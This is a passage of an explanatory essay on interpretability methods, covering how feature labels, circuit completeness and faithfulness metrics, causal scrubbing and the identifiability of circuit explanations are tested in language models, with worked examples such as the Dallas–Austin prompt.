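Suppose a researcher labelled the second feature "hair" and tested the label by steering. The test would succeed completely, but the label would probably be wrong about what the feature detects, since none of the tokens that most activate it are among the hair words it promotes. The first feature has the opposite problem. Its label describes the input well, but steering with the feature doesn't make the model write "primary".

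Few features scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the early layers and output scores were high in the late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Selecting features by output score also improved steering two- to threefold on a standard benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering.

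The Texas features lie between the city and the answer, so they may well resemble the middle-layer features, whose roles are hard to read from individual tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also find such features more abstract and harder to label than those near the input or the output.

### When an imperfect label is good enough

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretations are usually "much too coarse" to match exactly when a feature is active, but they find that imperfect labels still reveal significant structure in the graphs. In their acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in the name of the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, each in different cases and contexts. For the answer "DAG", all that matters is that the word begins with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. The label "Digital" therefore describes their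 role in this circuit correctly, even though it misses the differences between them.

An imperfect label is therefore good enough if the circuit claim would be true under every label that is still plausible. The claim about Dallas is that the model identifies the state before it names the capital. This would still be true if the right label were "the state this prompt asks about", because the features would still represent Texas as an intermediate step. But if the right label were "say a Texan city", the claim would be false, because the model would go from Dallas to a list of cities without representing the state.

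Imperfect labels are also less reliable when researchers apply them to new prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger transcoders tended to be even more specific. The label may fit a group of such features, but if suppressing one of them stops the model from saying "during" on one prompt, researchers can't assume it will do the same on another.

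### Narrowing a label with varied prompts

Lamsiyah and colleagues regard selected activating examples as weak evidence for a feature description, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. They say stronger evidence requires tests that distinguish the feature from similar ones, and hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the positive examples but lack the property in the label.

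For "Texas", useful positive examples would refer to the state in different ways, such as "the Lone Star State" or "the state where the Alamo stands". Hard negatives would keep everything else similar, such as the same question about New Orleans or Savannah. A cake recipe would be a poor negative because the features should be inactive on it under all four labels in the earlier table.

Testing a label requires prompts that vary the property it names while holding everything else fixed, and prompts that do the reverse. Rewording the same question isn't enough. The 12 neurons Yavuz studied kept their effect on rephrased and new questions about capitals, but their activations barely changed from one capital to another.

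Such tests narrow a label but never prove it. Researchers can check all 10,000 addition problems, but the resulting plots don't show what a feature does outside addition. Nobody can list every text that might concern Texas. Testers can rule out only the rival labels that someone has thought of, and it makes sense to start with those that would change the claim about the circuit.

### Evidence specific to the named variable

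Varied prompts test what activates a feature. Interventions need a comparable control, because an edit may work for reasons that have nothing to do with the variable in the label. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for this. Every positive result needs a matched control that lacks the identity of the variable, and only the excess over this control counts as evidence:

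specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control.

Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to models explaining their own answers. Each model received a multiple-choice question with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to explain their answers, and Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation used information about which option the cue named.

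One test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the measured output by 0.194. Copying activations from a run whose cue named a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost the whole effect came from inserting activations of any kind rather than from transferring information about the cue.

In another test, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions from which the option in the cue could be recovered, then erased them from the model's state. In the model with the largest effect, this changed the explanation run more than erasing a random direction with similar geometry did, so the result would have passed the usual random control. Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions by the same procedure after scrambling which option belonged to which cue. Erasing these reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, although they contained no correct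 information about the cue. The standard requires the upper end of this share's confidence interval to be below 50%.

A fourth model passed on one of the measures, but Eftekharizadeh does not treat this as proof. A pass is necessary for the claim but not sufficient, for two reasons. First, the edits in the two arms differed in size, because directions of equal length can still remove different amounts from a model's state. Second, changing the cue changed both which option it named and whether it agreed with the answer the model had to explain.

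The swaps on the Dallas prompt do well on the comparison between sources, because features from each source prompt led to that prompt's own capital. The audit of edit sizes gives reason to be cautious about the 78% for "Atlanta" and the 97% for "Sacramento", because the same steering factor produces edits of different sizes when the features' original activations differ.

The Oakland prompt still differs from the Dallas prompt in city, state, region and answer, so the swap shows that the features carry something specific to the Oakland prompt, but not which of these it is. A researcher could separate these possibilities by taking the California features from a prompt with a different kind of answer, such as "The state containing Oakland has the nickname". If those features still turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" at their natural strength, "California" would be a better label than "say a Californian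 city". Features from a prompt about Portland, Oregon, would test the region. If they produced "Salem", a label such as "western US state" would be too broad, because it gives no reason to expect "Salem" rather than "Sacramento".

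## Does it show that the circuit is complete?

Suppose Lindsey's team had missed the "say a capital" features in the Dallas graph. Suppressing the Texas features would still have made "Austin" unlikely, and the California swap would still have produced "Sacramento", because the overlooked features would have kept working. An intervention on one component leaves the rest of the model running, so its result is little evidence that the described circuit is complete, since the result would be about as likely if half the components were missing from the description.

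A large effect is no better evidence that a circuit is complete than a small one. If two components must work together, removing one stops the behaviour even if nobody has found the other. To learn whether anything important is missing, researchers have to intervene on the components outside the circuit, ideally all of them at once, and check whether the named components can still produce the behaviour. With an attribution graph, they can also do a check that takes less work, by adding up how much of the influence in the graph comes from interpretable nodes.

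### How much of the influence a graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge in the graph and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. One node's influence on another is then the sum of the values of all paths between them, where a path's value is the product of its edges. Every path traced backwards from the answer ends at either an input token or an error node, which represents something the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

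They compute two scores from this, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines as follows:

- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the answer count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence between the input tokens and the answer that passes only through features.

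Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates B, and B promotes the answer. If each step receives 80% of its input from the previous one and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.80. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, because errors enter at all three steps. Long chains therefore lower the replacement score much more than the completeness score.

| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
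|---|---|---|
| "Examiner interviews are available via" (telephone), cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| The same prompt, separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", pruned to 55 nodes | 0.70 | not reported |
| Dallas on Gemma-2-2B, 21 features labelled by people | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Dallas on Gemma-2-2B, 458 features grouped automatically | 0.83 | 0.53 |

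The first three rows come from Ameisen and colleagues and the last two from Birardi and Paulo. The transcoders in the first two rows have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because separate transcoders produce longer chains.

Pruned nodes count as errors in the acronym graph, so its completeness score falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough to read therefore leaves out a good deal, even by the more lenient of the two scores.

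In the human-labelled Dallas graph, only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes entirely through the 21 labelled features. Yet amplifying a few of them at a time changed the answer to "Austin" for 38 of 49 states. The automatic grouping has a replacement score of 0.53, but it succeeded on only two more states. Steering can therefore work well on a subgraph that carries a minority of the influence, and its success rate is a poor measure of how much influence the subgraph carries.

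### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have no inputs, because the local replacement model holds them fixed. In the original model, what they represent depends on earlier layers, but the graph doesn't show how. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the features behind the refusal.

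Pruning then removes nodes with little influence, and the published diagrams highlight only part of what remains. The scores apply to the underlying graphs, not the diagrams, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the diagrams are sufficient.

Other omissions, such as how the model decides where to attend, do not affect the scores at all. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answers "B" largely because of a feature that responds to the text following "(B)". The graph leaves out the interesting part, how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

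The researchers later found three features that seem to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They suspect the features direct attention to the right option, but much of this account is conjecture. Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it could have a completeness score of 1 and still miss this step.

A graph also omits features whose inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are suppressed to zero activation, so the graph doesn't show them. Multiplying their activation by a steering factor wouldn't reveal them either, because the result would still be zero. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking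 at features active for at least one of the two names.

### Running the circuit without the rest of the model

Tests of whole circuits are older than attribution graphs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for such tests when they described the circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes the sentences about Mary and John. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences with three different names.

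The criterion of faithfulness requires the average margin between the right and the wrong name to stay close to the whole model's when every head outside the circuit is removed. The whole model's margin was 3.56 and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of the performance.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose the model gives the right answer if component D is active together with either A or B, and a researcher has found only A and D. These two are enough to produce the answer, so the circuit is perfectly faithful without B. Wang and colleagues' second criterion, completeness, catches the omission by removing the same subset *K* of the circuit from both the circuit and the whole model. For every choice of *K*, the gap

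|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. In the example, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the results are:

| Removed from both (*K*) | Circuit | Whole model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only removing A reveals that something outside the circuit can take its place. Removing the whole circuit does not, because B needs D too.

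A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads with the same function, and subsets that a search algorithm built one head at a time to maximize the gap. The random subsets and the classes produced only small gaps, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. The circuit therefore fails the criterion, although the researchers could not interpret the subsets responsible, which mixed heads with different functions.

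"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The third criterion, minimality, requires every component to matter in at least one situation. For each head, the researchers looked for other heads whose removal made it matter. A backup head, for example, has little effect until the heads it can replace are removed. In these tests, every head in the circuit changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value.

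Recent work usually replaces the search over subsets with two measurements. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), researchers measure performance *m* with only the circuit running and with only the rest of the model running, and set whatever is not running to its average activation:

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

completeness = [*m*(rest) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

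A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (For an attribution graph, by contrast, a high completeness score is good.) These two measurements correspond to the first and last rows of the table above, so they would miss component B. They take much less compute than a search, though, and can detect simpler omissions.

The rest of the model may also score above zero for reasons unrelated to whether the circuit is complete. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the rest of the model scored 0.1 to 0.2 after the circuit was removed, but so did randomly constructed circuits. It is therefore fairer to compare the remaining model's score with that of random circuits than with zero.

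Beating random circuits of the same size is not a very demanding test of the circuit itself, though, because a small random set of connections will seldom contain a working path from the prompt to the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets.

Some researchers accept an incomplete circuit from the start. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. This is a reasonable way to find a model's main route, but it favours circuits that leave out backups.

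### Replacing everything an explanation calls irrelevant

The tests so far treat a circuit as a list of parts. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) also tests what the parts are supposed to represent. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram that assigns a meaning to each important part of the model. An algorithm then works back from the output to the input, making every kind of replacement that the explanation permits in a single run. It replaces an important activation with its value on another input with the same meaning, and an unimportant one with its value on a random input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

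On the Dallas prompt, for example, the algorithm could give the Texas features their activations from a question about Houston, because both cities are in Texas. It would also give everything outside the circuit the activations from questions about random cities. If the circuit and its labels were right, the model would still answer "Austin".

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. They made three claims about how the transformer works. Testing the first and second claims together preserved 88% of its performance, testing the first and third preserved 84%, and testing all three preserved 72%. A more specific explanation allows more replacements, so it can fail in more ways.

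They then tested the standard account of induction heads, which is that they find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, this account preserved only 35% of the performance. When they added several pathways, including one that compares three consecutive tokens instead of one, the figure rose to 86%. The standard account was partly right but left out much of the mechanism.

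An incomplete explanation can still pass. Suppose the named components add 3 to the margin, an overlooked component adds 1, and another subtracts 1. The named components alone then reproduce the model's margin of 3 exactly, because the two overlooked components cancel out. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest letting an adversary make the explanation more specific wherever this changes the result most.

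Researchers have not used causal scrubbing much since. In a later comment on the article, co-author Buck Shlegeris said this was because the method is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which Shlegeris thinks they are. Another commenter pointed out that several explanations of toy models had held up well.

### Six circuits put to the test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests:

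- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the whole model are about equally likely to do better than each other.
- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the original model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit changes its performance more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

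They applied the tests to two circuits built by hand into tiny transformers and to four discovered in trained models. One of the discovered circuits predicts the next variable name in a computer program's documentation. Another, the greater-than circuit, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
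|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Program documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The hand-built circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The two discovered circuits that passed any test come from toy transformers, and the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

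Despite these failures, the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they aren't arbitrary. Removing about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the circuit for Mary and John, hardly changed the circuit's faithfulness, so both also contained surplus connections.

Shi and colleagues also found that the damage caused by removing a circuit is a poor measure of its quality. When they replaced activations with those from a slightly altered prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. A large effect from removing a circuit therefore doesn't show that the circuit contains everything important.

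### Why the same circuit gets different scores

The 87% for the Mary and John circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the measurement with small changes to the method.

| Change to the original method | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Remove individual connections instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well above 100% |
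| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | lower, though not significantly when removing connections |
| Ignore the token positions named in the circuit | lower |
| Average over more prompts to obtain the replacement values | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | much higher |

Even the last change, which only affects the order of the calculation, can change the result. Suppose the model's margin is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

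The average also hides large differences between prompts. The circuit did not match the model well on many individual sentences, and in a few extreme cases its score was in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit can look faithful on average because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. They recommend reporting the worst cases too.

Methods sometimes disagree about what belongs in a circuit because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each character's position. Setting this connection to zero destroys the calculation, so it seems to belong in the circuit. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the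 positions are the same in every input, so by this method it doesn't belong.

Earlier researchers decided which connections were correct by replacing activations with zeros. They then judged search algorithms that instead used activations from other inputs as replacements, and the algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct connections and to run the search, three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

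The choice of replacement values thus partly defines what the circuit is supposed to explain. A complete circuit for the Dallas prompt needs the "say a capital" features if the values come from unrelated text, but not if they come from questions about other state capitals. Both choices are legitimate, but the second only requires the circuit to explain how the model picks Austin among the capitals, which is narrower than explaining how it arrives at Austin. Ameisen and colleagues similarly suggest comparing attribution graphs across families of prompts and leaving out the features that all the prompts share.

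*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The test kept 67 attention heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. With averages from ordinary text as replacements, the margin fell from +1.13 to between −0.79 and −0.88, so the circuit preserved none of the behaviour. The paper stresses that the result depends heavily on the choice of replacement. The test also left all other positions intact, so it covers how the model reads out the answer but not how it gathers the information from the examples.

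A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on the prompts and the scoring. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit with 5% of the connections had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the kind of two-person sentence used to find it, −0.41 on sentences with added filler, and −0.62 on sentences about three people. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports a problem with scoring only the first token of an answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5". When the researchers scored complete answers on this arithmetic task, most of the circuits they had found on language tasks were less faithful to the model than before.

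Barez and colleagues have proposed a common framework for evaluating such claims, but methods still vary. Of the 2026 papers discussed above, the one on neurons replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, the one that tests 75 circuits uses values from other prompts, and the one on animacy restores the circuit in a run on an altered prompt. A faithfulness of 85% in one of these papers therefore can't be compared directly with 85% in another.

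### What an incomplete circuit can still tell us

Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits "only a partial description of the model's computation" but argue that the mechanisms they found are still interesting. This is a good defence of many circuit claims. If the model has a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, it still has that route after researchers discover a second one.

The circuit for Mary and John also led to a successful prediction despite being incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' account, the model finds the right name partly by detecting which name occurs twice. They therefore added a sentence to the passages so that both names occur twice. In one passage, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and the model has to complete a sentence about whom John gave some milk to. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.7% for the original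 sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

Shlegeris is much more pessimistic and doubts that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. He recommends judging research on model internals by how much it helps with practical tasks. By that standard, a partial circuit can be valuable if it helps predict or control what a model does.

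An incomplete circuit is a much weaker basis for claims about what a model does not do than for claims about what it does. Finding a route through Texas gives no reason to think the model hasn't also memorised the answer. Someone who studied only the features active on a question about Michael Jordan would have no reason to suspect that the model has a mechanism for declining to answer, so they could not anticipate what happens when that mechanism fails.

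## Does it rule out rival explanations?

Even a complete circuit may not be the only one that fits the evidence. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could have come from only one value of it. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't identify either of them, because 4 and 6 fit as well as 3 and 7. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable only if no other explanation meets the same standard on the same evidence.

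Even when many accounts fit the evidence, a claim is established if it is true in all of them. If two numbers add up to 10, we can't tell what they are, but we know their average is 5. Similarly, if every account of the Dallas prompt that fits the evidence includes a step for the state, that step is established, even if the accounts differ on which parts of the model carry it out.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference, which no amount of looking at the filings or weighing them would. A new kind of experiment can therefore exclude rival explanations that repeating the old experiments cannot.

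Two explanations can differ without being rivals. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced circuits through MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. According to Yavuz, the paper found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps of a city–state–capital task, and showed that steering them could change the answer. That account uses different units from Anthropic's, but both include a step for the state.

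### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the kind of question they answer, following a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its training.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
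| Association: do certain activations predict refusal? | One can read off refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

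Evidence of one kind does not justify a claim further down the table. A feature intervention usually answers the second question, but only for the prompts researchers tested. It does not show that the edited components are necessary or that no others could produce the same effect, so it does not justify calling them "the mechanism", which implies both.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. A common example was describing a patching result as "the circuit". The count depends on how they interpreted everyday verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some papers may be following the field's conventions.

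Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed in the second run, such as attention patterns or backup components, and Joshi and colleagues rightly ask researchers to specify this. A rerun still can't show whether an explanation is unique, because it tests only the components that the researcher edited.

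### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- Circuit first: they ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way of reading a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. There were 536 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 altogether.
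- Algorithm first: they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm required. They found 159 matches that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

A circuit can have so many readings because the researcher decides which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In another XOR network from the same paper, one neuron has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when exactly one is 1. The neuron means "not both" if the dividing line between 0 and 1 is low, and "exactly one", which is already the network's answer, if the line is high. In one reading, the last step copies this answer to the output. In another, the last step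 doesn't use this neuron and instead reverses the value of a different neuron that means "both the same".

These two readings disagree about which neuron determines the output, so a researcher could separate them by changing one neuron and holding the other fixed. The circuit-first search did not require readings to pass such a test, so we can learn little from its 45,500 readings about what interventions can exclude. The 159 matches are more relevant, since each passed every intervention in the test. But two inputs of 0 or 1 have only four combinations, so there were only 16 pairs of runs to copy between, which is a small number of tests for so many candidates.

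The searches were repeated on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. So a larger network has room for more explanations, but a more demanding task excludes some of them. Language models are much larger than these networks and do much more, so we can't use these counts to predict how many explanations a language model would allow. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros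 from ones, which suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem.

### From "Scar" to "Simba"

The same question arises for a language model in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a recent essay from the AI company Goodfire. Cammarata argues there that researchers can study a model's own neurons directly, because most have one main function. The essay calls this a working hypothesis. Yavuz describes one of its examples, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who killed Simba's father. When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons found in an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 91%.

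This shows that the 18 neurons matter, but four of them might have been enough, or a completely different group might have worked as well. Yavuz investigated this in three smaller models, using 12 neurons at a time, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. The questions were two-step chains such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final one is Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and counted the answer as flipped if the model then scored the intermediate answer above the final one.

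| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range across chains | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped chains with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

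The full group was therefore rarely necessary, and in many chains two separate parts of it could each flip the answer. Neurons whose effects add up would explain this more simply than two rival circuits would. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin between the two answers by 1, whatever the starting margin. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If it starts at 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap.

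Yavuz's measurements fit fairly well with the idea that the subsets are interchangeable parts of one signal. The neurons' effects were roughly additive (*R*² of 0.84 to 0.90), although subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. Separate flipping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This link with the model's confidence also fits the idea, but it is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen.

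The search covered only 12 selected neurons at the prompt's last token, so there could be separate subsets elsewhere in the model even when it found none. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the margin and did not check what text the model would write. In the *Lion King* chain, the four subsets of four neurons that Yavuz did check in Qwen all produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons.

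"Simba" is also weaker evidence than "Sacramento" was on the Dallas prompt. When these small models fail on a two-step question, they usually give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. An edit that only disrupts the second step could therefore produce "Simba" without supplying any information about Simba. Yavuz tested this by inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question. These lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, while activations from the matching first step lowered it by 152% to 189%. These figures are medians, and results varied widely between chains, but they suggest that about half of the effect is disruption.

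### Matching a network to any algorithm

In Yavuz's experiments and Anthropic's, the researchers choose which units to change. Other methods learn where an algorithm's variables are in the network, and the freedom to search for them can make success meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines alignment maps, which translate a network's hidden state into a new set of variables and back again. A researcher assigns some of the new variables to steps of an algorithm, changes them, translates the result back, and lets the rest of the network run. The algorithm counts as a match if the network's output always changes as the algorithm's would. In DAS, the method behind the misleading directions discussed earlier, the map is essentially a rotation.

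Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, every network matches every algorithm that meets these conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

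The reason is roughly that if every input still has a distinct hidden state, the map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs that the edited variables came from, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The network then appears to follow the algorithm even though the map computed the answer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. In practice, Sutter and colleagues often found one. They used the sentences about Mary and John and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly on held-out test examples. Two small trained models also largely matched it, although they couldn't do the task. For one algorithm on a simpler task, the match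 never rose above chance, apparently because the map wasn't powerful enough.

Restricting the map makes the claim meaningful again. With linear maps, a near-perfect match to the name-order algorithm appeared only in the fully trained version of the largest model, and the match improved as the model learned the task. A stricter option is to require each variable to correspond to particular neurons. Both restrictions assume something about how the network stores information, and there is evidence that models store some concepts non-linearly. Too tight a restriction will miss those concepts, but success is trivial if the map is unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two problems.

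Repeating the search on a network with random weights is a partial safeguard. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a learned algorithm. The theorem is less of a threat to the Dallas experiment because nobody trained the transcoder's features to change the answer.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Some apparent rivals are variants of one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and must continue with D. The researchers searched for circuits separately in five conditions (rare words, common words, two frequency levels in between, and a mix). They ran the search three times per condition in each of five models, which gave them 75 circuits.

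The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same condition shared on average only 38% of their combined connections, and two from different conditions shared 37%. A researcher who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words might easily conclude that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

To test whether the connections found in only one condition were specialised, the researchers added them to the connections found in all conditions. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with the kind of words used to find them, but these improved performance on the other kinds of words by 81% to 97% as much. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions also recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal states between runs with rare and common words gave no sign of separate mechanisms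 either.

To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the rules depended on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss very small effects, or specialisation at particular token positions or within a component.

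In other cases, the circuits seem to work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Franco and colleagues, who found in 2026 that differently worded versions of the Mary and John sentences lead to different families of circuits. The same attention head can carry different signals in each family. It also cites Mahaut and Franzon, who reported in 2025 that models can produce similar-looking repetition by different internal computations. To find out whether two circuits work differently, researchers have to run each one on the inputs used to find the other, because a list of the components that differ is not enough to tell.

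Two proposed circuits may also both be real. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts through several interpretable paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Explanations that describe different paths conflict only if one is presented as complete.

### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

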